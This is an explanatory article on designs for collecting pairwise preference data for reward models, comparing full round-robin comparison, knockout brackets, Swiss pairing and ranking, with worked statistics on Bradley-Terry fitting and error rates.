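# Knockout tournaments versus full pairwise comparison for collecting preference data

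## Four ways to collect preferences over model outputs

Preference data records choices between outputs of an AI model. A language model produces two or more responses to a prompt, and a rater, who may be a person or another AI model, picks the best one. Developers use these records to teach models things that are hard to write down as rules, such as when an answer is too long or what counts as a helpful tone.

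Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT, uses preference data to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the technique into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, higher for responses that raters would probably prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its responses high scores.

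The reward model exists because human judgement is slow and expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a small amount of human judgement can be enough to train a system. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip in three to five seconds. They judged less than 1% of the system's behaviour, and a reward model trained on their choices scored the rest.

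Two responses to a prompt allow only one comparison, but eight make 28 possible pairs, so a developer has to decide how to compare them. The developer can pay raters to compare all 28 pairs, run a knockout tournament, repeatedly pair responses with similar records so far, or show a rater all eight at once and ask for the best.

### Why raters compare instead of scoring

The choice of comparison method matters because raters mostly can't give each response a reliable mark out of ten. One rater may give a seven where another gives a five, and the same rater's marks may drift over an afternoon. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained marks, while tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers.

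*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports the most direct test on ordinary workers. The researchers ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers on each. Some workers gave numbers and others compared pairs. The researchers converted the numbers into orderings so that they could count errors the same way for both groups. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time on all seven tasks. When workers judged distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for orderings built from numerical estimates.

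But the gap was smaller on the two tasks most like judging a chatbot's answer. The error rates were 29% versus 31% for advertising taglines, and 22% versus 27% for the relevance of image search results. These tasks have no right answer, so "error" only means that workers disagreed with one another.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for matters of taste. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them on a five-point scale. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, which could have explained the difference, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalized the number of judgements. The result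 may not carry over to chatbot answers.

AI judges have a similar problem with scoring. In *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge scored a model's outputs one at a time. As the model improved, the scores for a single prompt bunched into a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When the judge scored the same outputs again, each score changed by about as much as the scores differed between outputs.

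A comparison conveys less information than a score, since it has only two possible outcomes and a mark out of 100 can take a hundred values. It also doesn't measure absolute quality, so one of eight responses to a prompt will win even if all eight are wrong. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer in a preference dataset is better than the alternatives shown but may not be good.

### Rater noise and the Bradley-Terry model

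Rater noise is random error in judgements, which sometimes makes the better response lose. Raters often disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four short texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired raters only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Some of this disagreement surely reflects differences in taste, but agreement rates alone cannot separate those from error.

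Theorists usually treat a comparison as the toss of a weighted coin. In *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), every pair of options has a fixed probability that the first beats the second, and the first counts as better if that probability is above one half. The closer the probability is to one half, the more times a rater must repeat the comparison before the winner is clear. Halving the distance from one half roughly quadruples the number of repeats.

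The Bradley-Terry model adds structure to these coins. It gives every response a score, r, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Then A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73%, and A beats C 88%. Adding 100 to all three scores does not change these percentages. Developers commonly train a reward model with this formula, adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

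*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about raters that leads to the formula. Every response has a true score, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases toward two responses follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. Under these assumptions, the randomness comes from which rater gets the task, so the developer would learn more by asking a second rater but not by asking the same one again. Other explanations of the randomness lead to the same formula, so a good fit cannot show which one is true.

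The plain formula is known to fit easy cases poorly. Its predicted chance of a wrong answer falls toward zero as the gap in scores grows, but people sometimes misread things or click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of a correct choice at 95%.

The model also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A stricter condition, useful when raters are noisy, is strong stochastic transitivity. It means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the winner in either of those pairings. The three responses above satisfy it, since 88% is more than 73%. Real preferences can break both rules and even form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

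### Three reasons to collect comparisons

Developers want different things from a set of comparisons, and the best design depends on which of them they want.

Sometimes the aim is to find the single best response, as when a system generates several candidate answers to a question and keeps only one. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes tournaments for this purpose, with an AI judge as the rater. Deciding which of two poor answers is worse is wasted effort here.

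A second aim is to rank all the responses. Zhang and colleagues need a full ranking because they turn each output's rank into a training signal for the model that produced it, so the order at the bottom matters as well as the order at the top.

The third aim is to gather pairs for training a reward model that scores new responses to new prompts well. The developer may have no further use for these eight responses.

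Sun and colleagues contrast this with ranking, using a public chatbot leaderboard as their example. The leaderboard compared 130 models using more than 1.7 million human judgements, or over 26,000 per model on average. In ordinary reward-model training, each response typically appears in exactly one comparison, which is far too few to estimate its score separately. When training works, it is because the reward model picks up features that many responses share. A design could therefore rank eight responses badly and still produce useful training pairs.

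### Eight responses under each design

Take one prompt with eight responses, and suppose for now that a rater judges each pair only once.

Under full comparison, raters compare each of the eight responses with the other seven. This takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons, where dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. No comparison depends on the result of another, so 28 raters could do them all at the same time. The usual ranking orders responses by their number of wins.

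A knockout between eight responses starts with four comparisons. The four winners meet in two semi-finals, and the winners of those meet in a final. The three rounds take seven comparisons in total, because each comparison eliminates one response and seven of the eight must be eliminated.

The Swiss system eliminates nobody. Csató and Sziklai (2026), in *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, trace it to a Swiss teacher, Julius Müller, and a chess tournament of 1895. The organizer chooses the number of rounds, and players with similar records meet in each one. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) applies the same rule to items that raters judge, matching each item with the one that has the closest running score.

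In a three-round Swiss tournament with eight responses, each round has four comparisons, for a total of 12. In the second round, winners play winners and losers play losers. In the third, the two responses with two wins meet, the two with none meet, and the four with one win form two pairs. The matches among unbeaten responses form a knockout, which takes seven comparisons. The other five give the developer information about responses that have already lost.

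In a best-of-8 pick, a rater reads all eight responses and names the best. This one choice gives seven preference pairs, since the winner beat each of the others. A knockout among eight responses also gives seven pairs, but the winner appears in only three of them. The other four compare responses that did not win the tournament.

| Design | Judging tasks | Rounds, one after another | Responses to read, counting repeats |
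|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | 28 | 1 | 56 |
| Knockout | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Three-round Swiss | 12 | 3 | 24 |
| Best-of-8 pick | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The number of comparisons is only part of the effort a design requires, although people often treat it as the whole and theorists usually measure effort that way. It matters especially as the set of responses grows. Sixteen responses need 120 comparisons under full comparison and 15 in a knockout. Zhang and colleagues consider full comparison impractical during training, even with an AI judge, because the number of comparisons grows too quickly. They use it mainly as a benchmark for designs that need fewer comparisons.

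Knockout and Swiss tournaments also involve waiting, because each round must finish before the next can start. The delay may be only a nuisance with an AI judge, but it can be much longer with human data. According to Lambert, outside vendors deliver data in weekly batches, and a typical contract runs for about six weeks. If each round had to wait for a batch, three rounds would take half the contract. A vendor whose software pairs responses on the fly would avoid most of that delay.

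The methods also differ in how much raters have to read. With eight responses of 500 words each, full comparison means reading 28,000 words of responses, a knockout 7,000 and a best-of-8 pick 4,000. Raters also have to read the prompt for each task, unless the same rater does all the tasks for that prompt. Ziegler and colleagues asked their raters to choose among four texts instead of two because a rater who has already read and understood the prompt can judge several responses to it with little extra effort. The table makes the best-of-8 pick look easier than it is, though, because word counts don't reflect that holding eight long answers in mind is harder than holding two.

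### How much a set of comparisons can settle

Any method of fully ranking eight responses needs at least 16 comparisons in the worst case, even with a perfect rater. Eight responses can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways, and each order must produce a different pattern of results. A comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons have at most 2^k patterns. Fifteen comparisons allow only 32,768 patterns, while sixteen allow 65,536. A careful sorting procedure never needs more than 16.

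A knockout has seven comparisons, so it can produce only 128 patterns of results. Without errors, it identifies the best response but leaves 315 possible orders for the full set. The second-best response could be any of the three that lost to the winner. A three-round Swiss has 12 comparisons and allows at most 4,096 patterns, about a tenth of the number a full ranking requires. Csató and Sziklai cite a result that is consistent with this count: with eight players, three rounds and no upsets, the Swiss system gets first and last place right but not the middle. A best-of-8 pick has eight possible results and leaves the other seven responses in any of 5,040 orders.

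Full comparison uses 28 comparisons, easily enough to determine the true order. A method that needs only 16 has to choose later comparisons based on earlier results, so it must wait for those results. If the developer must fix all the pairs in advance, no pair is safe to leave out, because its two responses might be neighbors in the true order, and then no other comparison could show which is better.

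## The case for comparing every pair

Psychologists were comparing every pair of items long before reward models existed. Barrett, in *The Order of Merit Method and the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1913), had people judge weights, samples of handwriting and the truth of propositions this way. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), added a theory of what the results measure.

Thurstone started from the fact that people contradict themselves when they judge the same pair twice. He supposed that a sample of handwriting makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. These impressions follow a bell-shaped normal distribution around a typical value, and people prefer whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. Two samples of similar quality will often trade wins, while a very good one will almost always beat a very bad one. The share of wins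 therefore indicates how far apart two samples are. In the simplest version, where impressions of every sample vary equally and independently, the formula is:

distance between A and B = √2 × z(p)

Here p is the share of judgements that A wins, and z(p) converts that share into standard deviations on the normal curve. If A wins 76% of the time, z is about 0.71 and the distance is 1. The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two usually give very similar results. It traces the logistic version to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo, and says Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952.

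Thurstone's method needs a lot of data because it requires a share of wins for every pair. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone described the ideal as one person judging each pair several hundred times. A group of people who each judge every pair once can replace that person, but Thurstone warned against this if prejudices split the group into camps, a warning that also applies to comparing chatbot answers on divisive subjects.

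### From a table of results to scores

Full comparison produces a table showing how often each response beat each of the others. The simplest way to score the responses is to count wins. A response's Borda score is its total number of wins or, equivalently, its average win rate against the others. Its Copeland score is the number of opponents it beat more than half the time.

If raters judge each pair once, a response's Copeland and Borda scores are the same. If they judge each pair several times, the two scores can rank the responses differently. Suppose raters judge each pair of three responses ten times. A beats B 6–4 and C 6–4, while B beats C 10–0. A has the higher Copeland score because it beat both opponents, but B has the higher Borda score because it has 14 wins to A's 12.

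The developer can also fit a Bradley-Terry model, choosing the scores that make the actual results most likely. At the best fit, each response's actual wins equal the wins the model predicts for it:

wins of A = sum over opponents B of (comparisons of A with B) × P(A beats B)

In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) works through a taste test of four versions of a product. The testers compared some pairs much more often than others, and never compared version 3 with version 4.

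| Version | Comparisons | Wins | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 66 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 261 | 205 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 117 | 56 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 | 0.143 |

A version's strength is e^r, where r is its Bradley-Terry score, rescaled so that the four strengths add up to 1. Its chance of beating another version is its strength divided by the sum of their two strengths. The model predicts that version 1 will win 24.1 of its 140 comparisons with version 2, 17.3 of 54 with version 3, and 24.5 of 57 with version 4. These add up to 66, its actual number of wins.

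A computer finds the strengths by correcting them in rounds, starting with all four at 0.25. For each version, it divides the number of comparisons with each opponent by the sum of the two current strengths, and adds up the results. It divides the version's wins by that total to get a new strength, then rescales the four new strengths to add up to 1. Version 1 drops to 0.137 after one round and 0.119 after two, and about ten rounds are typically enough for four-decimal accuracy. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) applies the same method to an AI judge's choices between research proposals, counting a tie as half a win for each.

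Version 1 has the second-most wins but the lowest strength. More than half of its comparisons were against version 2, the strongest, and it lost most of its comparisons with versions 3 and 4 too. It has more wins than they do only because it was compared more than twice as often.

This can't happen under full comparison if raters judge every pair equally often. Suppose response A has a higher fitted score than response B. Then A has a better predicted chance than B against every other response, and a better than even chance against B itself. A therefore has more predicted wins than B and, since predicted wins equal actual wins, more actual wins too. So the fitted model and the Borda score always give the same order, although the Copeland score may differ, as in the three-response example above.

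Sports statisticians use this link in reverse to rank teams after an uneven season. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (2004) defines a "round-robin winning percentage", the share of games a team would be expected to win if it played every other team equally often. In the taste test, version 1's percentage would be 31%, the lowest of the four.

A developer who only wants an order can therefore count wins and skip the model. The model also estimates distances between responses, but fitting it to a small table can fail. If one response wins all seven of its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so the best score is infinite. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes a common fix that pulls extreme records slightly toward the middle. With a typical setting, seven wins out of seven count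 as 6.7 wins, and zero wins count as 0.3. Under full comparison, the fix changes the distances but not the order.

### What the extra comparisons buy

Because every response faces the same opponents, none can do well through an easy draw. A mistaken judgement also does limited damage. A strong response that wrongly loses its first comparison is eliminated from a knockout, but under full comparison it loses only one of seven possible wins.

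In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) use full comparison in a proof about choosing one acceptable response from several. The rater is a trained comparison model, and they assume that it chooses correctly whenever exactly one of the two responses is acceptable. Suppose three of eight responses are acceptable. Each of them beats all five unacceptable ones, so it has at least five wins. An unacceptable response can beat only the other four unacceptable ones, so it has at most four wins. The response with the most wins must therefore be acceptable, even if the rater chooses arbitrarily between acceptable responses.

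A knockout would also be safe under this assumption, since an acceptable response could lose only to another acceptable one. The designs differ when the rater makes a mistake. One wrong choice in the final of a knockout can make an unacceptable response the winner. Under full comparison, one wrong choice could give an unacceptable response five wins, but at least one acceptable response would still have six. This protection can fail if only one response is acceptable, since a single mistake can be enough to keep it out of first place. The rater also has more chances to make a mistake in 28 comparisons than in seven.

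Fixing the schedule in advance lets raters work in parallel, and it also makes it possible to balance the order of comparisons. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* reviews ways to arrange home and away games in a round-robin and to even out "carryover effects", where one game affects the next. A developer could use similar schedules to balance which response raters see first in each pair and which comparison they have just finished.

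Comparing every pair also reveals inconsistent preferences, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In *Further Contributions to the Theory of Paired Comparisons* (1955), Kendall pointed out that paired comparisons can reveal cycles while a ranking rules them out, and he considered this a reason to compare pairs. The consistency test in Kendall and Babington Smith's *On the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1940) counts the cycles among groups of three. With eight responses, full comparison checks all 56 groups of three, while a knockout checks none because no three responses all meet one another.

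### The cost of a full table

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, which is the obvious objection to comparing every pair. The last column below is based on a rater spending one minute on each comparison.

| Responses | Pairs | Comparisons in a knockout | Time for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 120 | 15 | 2 hours |
| 32 | 496 | 31 | 8 hours 16 minutes |
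| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 82 hours 30 minutes |

These figures are for one prompt, with each pair judged once. Thurstone himself found the method burdensome. He noted in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931) that twenty items require 190 judgements. Judging each pair 200 times would require 38,000.

The growth in the number of pairs matters less with only four responses per prompt, which make six pairs. But six comparisons per prompt still add up over thousands of prompts, and the developer could spend the same money comparing one pair per prompt across six times as many prompts.

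Another objection is that many comparisons have predictable results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information from a comparison is p(1 − p), where p is one response's chance of winning. This is highest when the two responses are evenly matched. A comparison with a 55% favorite provides 25 times as much information as one with a 99% favorite. Hamilton and Tawn give this as the reason for adaptive schemes that match items of similar strength.

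Full comparison wastes more effort when the responses differ more in quality. If eight responses have Bradley-Terry scores spaced one point apart, the favorite has at least a 95% chance of winning in 15 of the 28 pairs. If the scores are only 0.2 apart, the best response beats the worst just 80% of the time, and every other pair is closer. Zhang and colleagues' AI judge gave increasingly similar scores to a model's outputs as the model improved, which suggests that closely spaced scores may be common late in training. Waste is a much stronger objection when the responses come from several models of very different ability. Even then, the developer doesn't know which pairs are lopsided until some results come in.

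### Comparing a balanced share of the pairs

Developers can keep many of the advantages of full comparison without comparing every pair. A balanced incomplete design covers only some of the pairs, chosen in advance so that every response appears equally often. David studied such designs in the early 1960s in *The Structure of Cyclic Paired-Comparison Designs*, starting from two minimum requirements set by Kendall: every item should appear equally often, and the comparisons should link all the items, directly or through others.

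Including every response in the comparisons doesn't guarantee that the comparisons link them all. Suppose raters compare responses A, B and C with one another, and D, E and F with one another. Each response appears twice, but no comparison shows whether the first three are better than the last three. When the links do exist, a fitted model can predict the results of missing comparisons. The taste testers never compared versions 3 and 4, but from their results against versions 1 and 2, the model predicts that version 3 would win 62% of the time. Kaiser and Serlin's theorem on how much data is needed, in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons*, shows that scores can be found even when a great deal is missing.

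David measured how much precision each comparison contributes, with full comparison set at 1. The smallest balanced design for eight items arranges them in a ring and compares each with its two neighbors, which takes eight comparisons and has an efficiency of 0.583. A better design splits the items into two groups of four and compares every item in one group with every item in the other. This takes 16 comparisons and has an efficiency of 0.942, so it gives about as much precision as 15 comparisons spread evenly over all 28 pairs. These figures assume every comparison is equally informative, so they are most accurate for closely matched responses.

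With fewer comparisons, responses no longer all face the same opponents, so the developer has to fit a model instead of counting wins. Some pairs may also remain undecided. If the two best responses are in the same group of four and the rater makes no mistakes, both win all four of their comparisons, and the results don't show which is better.

For large sets, random pairing is a simple alternative. No More Marking, a platform that schools use to assess pupils' writing, asks for 20 comparisons per item, according to Hamilton and Tawn. A school that submits 100 pieces of work makes 1,000 comparisons, about a fifth of the 4,950 possible pairs. At this rate the total grows in proportion to the number of items, not its square.

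### Asking one rater to sort the responses

A rater can also rank all the responses, and the developer can derive the pairwise preferences from the ranking. Thurstone gives the example of four items ranked B, D, A, C, which implies six preferences: B over D, A and C; D over A and C; and A over C. A ranking of eight responses implies 28. The raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked several responses at a time.

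Sorting takes less work than judging every pair. A rater can build the ranking one response at a time, comparing each new response with the middle one of those already ranked, then with the middle one of the remaining half, and so on. For eight responses, this takes at most 17 comparisons. However, a mistake can badly misplace a response, because a wrong first choice sends it into the wrong half.

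Early experiments with human raters found that sorting gave almost the same results as full comparison. In Barrett's experiment, the orders from the two methods had an average correlation of 0.987, and she recommended sorting because it took less time and labor. Thurstone reports a similar finding by Hevner, who had 370 people rank twenty samples of handwriting. But both results are averages over groups, and people can take in a handwriting sample at a glance, while ranking eight long chatbot answers is much harder. *Ranks in Sensory Measurement* warns that few people can compare even five objects at once, so the ranking may depend on a sorting procedure that they use without noticing.

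Sorting eight responses produces all 28 pairs, but the judgements aren't independent. If a rater puts B above D and D above A, then B above A follows. Twenty-eight separate yes-or-no judgements could come out in about 268 million ways, while eight responses have only 40,320 possible rankings. A rater who misreads one excellent answer and puts it last gets seven pairs wrong. Bradley's standard method of fitting the model assumes that judgements of different pairs are independent, so a developer who enters all 28 as separate judgements will be too confident in the scores. Sorting also hides any cycles in the rater's preferences. Independent evidence about the same pairs requires more raters or separate comparisons.

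## The case for knockout brackets

A developer who only wants the best response has little need to compare every pair. A knockout among n responses takes n − 1 comparisons, the fewest that can identify the best one even with a perfect rater, since every other response has to lose at least once. It also gives strong responses more comparisons. In a bracket of eight, raters see the winner three times and half of the responses only once. Later rounds tend to pair responses of similar quality, and those comparisons provide the most information.

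### How a bracket runs

Suppose eight responses, A to H, are drawn at random into four matches. A match is one pairing, which raters can settle with one comparison or several. In the first round, A beats B, C beats D, E beats F, and G beats H. In the semi-finals, A beats C and E beats G. A then beats E in the final.

Eight is a convenient number because it halves evenly down to one. With six responses, two can skip the first round (a bye) while the other four play two matches, leaving four for the next round. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, do something similar. They bring the total up to a power of two by adding dummy items that lose to every real one. Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, instead pair as many answers as possible in every round and give a bye only when the number is odd, so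 six answers become three and then two. Either way, six responses need five matches.

Whether byes come in the first round or later hardly affects the best player's chance of winning. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (Adler, Cao and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with six players whose Bradley-Terry strengths are 6, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The best player wins 44.2% of the time if the byes come in the first round, and 44.1% if all six play first and the bye comes later. But a bye does help the player who gets it, because it removes one chance to lose.

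Seeding uses a prior estimate of quality, such as scores from an older reward model, to keep strong responses apart. In a standard bracket of eight, one half pairs seed 1 with seed 8 and seed 4 with seed 5, and the other pairs seed 2 with seed 7 and seed 3 with seed 6, so the top two seeds can meet only in the final. In a random draw, the two best responses land in the same half three times out of seven, and when they do, at least one of them is eliminated before the final. However, seeding gives the favorites easier opponents, so a mistake in the prior scores can influence the result.

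In double elimination, a response is out after two losses. The first loss moves it to a second bracket, whose winner then meets the unbeaten winner of the first bracket. The second-bracket winner has to win twice, since the unbeaten response is also allowed one loss. Eight responses need 14 comparisons, or 15 if the final goes to a second match, which is about half of the 28 in a full pairwise comparison. However, double elimination takes six or seven rounds instead of the three in single elimination, a serious delay if human raters work in batches.

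### How errors compound

The best response has to win every match in an ordinary knockout. If it wins each one with probability p, whatever happened in earlier rounds, its chance of winning a bracket of n responses is:

chance of winning the bracket = p^(log2 n)

The exponent is the number of rounds. With eight responses and p = 0.7, the chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%.

| Chance of winning each match | 8 responses | 32 responses | 128 responses |
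|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 8% | 3% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 8% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 21% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 48% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 70% |

These chances are all better than a random pick, which would find the best of eight responses 12.5% of the time. But they fall as the bracket grows, so a larger set may contain a better response that the bracket is less likely to find. With eight responses and p = 0.7, double elimination raises the best response's chance of winning from 34% to 43%, but it needs about twice as many comparisons.

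Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove the formula in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, a study of AI agents that choose between machine-learning programs. Their trained AI judge picks the better of two programs 79.4% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a general-purpose language model. Using these accuracies as p would give a 50% and a 23% chance, respectively, of finding the best of eight. Lee and colleagues warn against this because p is the best response's chance of beating the opponents it actually meets, which usually differs from a judge's average accuracy over all pairs.

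Those opponents tend to get stronger in each round. Adler and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model with random pairing, the formula gives only an upper limit if p is the best player's average chance of beating each of the others. They also prove a lower limit, the best player's strength divided by the total strength of all the players. If eight responses have Bradley-Terry scores spaced 0.2 apart, the best one beats a randomly chosen opponent 68% of the time, and its chance of winning the bracket is between 23% and 32%.

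The formula also makes knockouts look worse by counting any winner other than the best response as a failure. When scores are this close, the second-best response may be almost as useful as the best. Adler and colleagues also show that a stronger player is always at least as likely to win the bracket as a weaker one, so when the best response loses, a good one is more likely to replace it than a bad one.

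The formula also assumes that errors in different rounds are independent. That assumption fails if one rater who dislikes tables judges the whole bracket, because a response with a table is then at the same disadvantage in every match.

### Repeating the late matches

A developer can reduce random errors by repeating matches, and this takes the fewest extra comparisons late in the bracket. Suppose the best response wins a single comparison 70% of the time. It then wins a match decided by the majority of three independent comparisons 78% of the time. In a bracket of eight, using three comparisons only in the final adds two comparisons and raises the best response's chance of winning the bracket from 34% to 38%. Using three only in the four first-round matches gives the same improvement but adds eight comparisons. With three in each semi-final and the final, the bracket takes 13 comparisons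 and the chance rises to 43%, about what double elimination achieves with 14 or 15.

Falahatgar and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called Knockout. The user chooses a tolerance, ε, and an acceptable chance of failure, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns an item that would beat the true best in at least 1/2 − ε of their comparisons. If ε is 0.05, the best item would beat the chosen one at most 55% of the time.

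Knockout pairs the surviving items at random in each round and compares each pair repeatedly. It stops a match early if one item has a clear lead, and otherwise goes by the majority when the match reaches its limit. In round i, that limit is:

comparisons per match = ln(2/δ_i) / (2ε_i²)

where ε_i = 0.26 × ε / 2^(i/3) and δ_i = δ / 2^i

The tolerances for the separate rounds add up to no more than ε, and the chances of failure to no more than δ. Since ε_i shrinks from round to round, each match gets at least 1.59 times as many comparisons as a match in the round before. But there are only half as many matches, so the cost of a round eventually falls by about a fifth each time. Costs that shrink this way have a finite sum, however many rounds there are. The total is therefore at most proportional to the number of items:

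total comparisons = O((n / ε²) × log(1/δ))

Here O means "at most a constant times". An earlier algorithm needed an extra factor that grew with the logarithm of n.

Knockout avoids that factor because only one match per round has to go right, the one with the best remaining item. It doesn't matter which of two mediocre items wins another match. The best item can even lose to one that is almost as good, which then takes its place. These small drops in quality could add up to a large one, so the tolerance for them gets stricter in each round.

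The proof requires strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. The inequality means that A's lead over C can't be more than A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, where an item's lead is its chance of winning minus one half. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the two smaller leads are 23 percentage points each, and A's lead over C is 38, less than their sum of 46. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, note that both the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's model satisfy the two conditions. The proof also requires that comparisons are independent and that the chances of winning stay the same over time.

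Ren and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For small enough ε and δ, some sets of n items satisfy all these assumptions but require every algorithm to make at least a constant times (n / ε²) × log(1/δ) comparisons. No other design can therefore improve on Knockout by more than a constant factor in the hardest cases. This is a strong theoretical argument for brackets, but it depends on preferences being orderly. If preferences form a cycle, the winner of a knockout can depend on the draw. Falahatgar and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, without restrictions on the probabilities, finding the best item takes a number of comparisons proportional to n², as full comparison does.

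The constant is also very large. For eight responses, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula allows about 17,000 comparisons for each first-round match, 33,000 for each semi-final and 60,000 for the final, or roughly 195,000 per prompt. Early stopping can greatly reduce this when one response is clearly better, but no developer would pay human raters for anything close to that limit. The useful lesson is to spend more of the labeling budget on late matches without aiming for the guarantee itself.

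Falahatgar and colleagues tested Knockout on simulated raters. In a model where the better item wins 60% of comparisons, Knockout needed fewer comparisons than the other algorithms they tried, with sets of 7 to 500 items. They also tested it in a model that breaks the triangle inequality, using ten items and nine noise settings. Knockout found the best item in all 100 runs at eight of the settings. At the ninth, where the top two items were almost tied, it returned the second-best in 10 of 100 runs. The simulated raters judged each comparison independently, so repeating a comparison provided new information. A real AI judge may make the same mistake each time it sees the same pair.

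### Picking the best of a model's answers

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tests a knockout against full comparison on real model outputs. It uses two AI judges, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained to reason before they choose between two responses. Another model wrote eight answers to each problem in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The judges then picked one answer to each problem, either by a knockout or by a round-robin scored with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The researchers also tried taking the majority of eight votes on each pair.

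| Judge | Votes per pair | Correct picks, knockout | Correct picks, round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1 | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| 32 billion | 1 | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 32 billion | 8 | 90.4% | 90.5% |

The knockout bracket was at most 0.3 percentage points worse than full pairwise comparison and used a quarter of the comparisons. With eight votes per pair, the gap was 0.1 points, but the knockout then needed 56 judgements.

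MATH is an easy setting for a bracket, though. Taking the most common answer scored 86.8%, and a perfect judge would have scored 91.7%, because some problems had no correct answer among the eight responses. That left little room for any design to stand out. Many problems also had several correct responses, and the knockout succeeds if any of them wins. A task with one clearly best response among eight would be a harder test.

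The researchers also used knockouts to choose among 32 answers to questions from three benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. The larger judge's picks were correct 77.4% of the time on average, or 79.7% with five votes per match. A bracket can therefore work with larger sets, but the researchers did not compare it with a round-robin here. To train a language model, they needed a reward for every response, so they compared each of eight responses with four randomly chosen opponents and calculated Elo ratings instead of running a knockout.

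Sandan and colleagues use a bracket to grade answers as well as to find a winner. Their AI judge gives both answers in a match a numerical grade, and the answer with the higher grade advances. An answer's final grade is the average of its grades from every match it played. They tested this on 1,120 answers to university exam questions and 2,100 translations, using three Llama models as judges and human grades as the standard.

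The average correlation with the human grades was 0.405 when the judges graded each answer alone, 0.441 with a knockout, and 0.475 when they also judged every pair in both orders. Some of this improvement may come from averaging several grades rather than from the bracket. But when the largest judge graded translations, the correlation fell sharply, from 0.397 to 0.268, even when it judged each pair in both orders. Sandan and colleagues suggest that this judge could already grade single translations well, and that seeing a second one only added noise.

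They also compared answers eliminated in the first round with those that advanced. When each pair was judged in both orders, the correlation for exam answers was 0.481 for the first group and 0.563 for the second. For translations, it was lower in the second group, at 0.149 compared with 0.231. This is weak evidence about the value of extra rounds because the answers that advance differ from those that don't. For example, a judge might find good exam answers easier to grade.

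### Turning a bracket into training pairs

In *T-pro 2.0*, the Gen-T Team (2025) used knockouts to train the reward model for a Russian language model. Several models write responses to each prompt, and a separate AI model judges the matches. The first matches are between models of similar size and type, to avoid easy comparisons that would teach the reward model little. This is almost the opposite of seeding. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the team leaves out pairs where the order changes the verdict.

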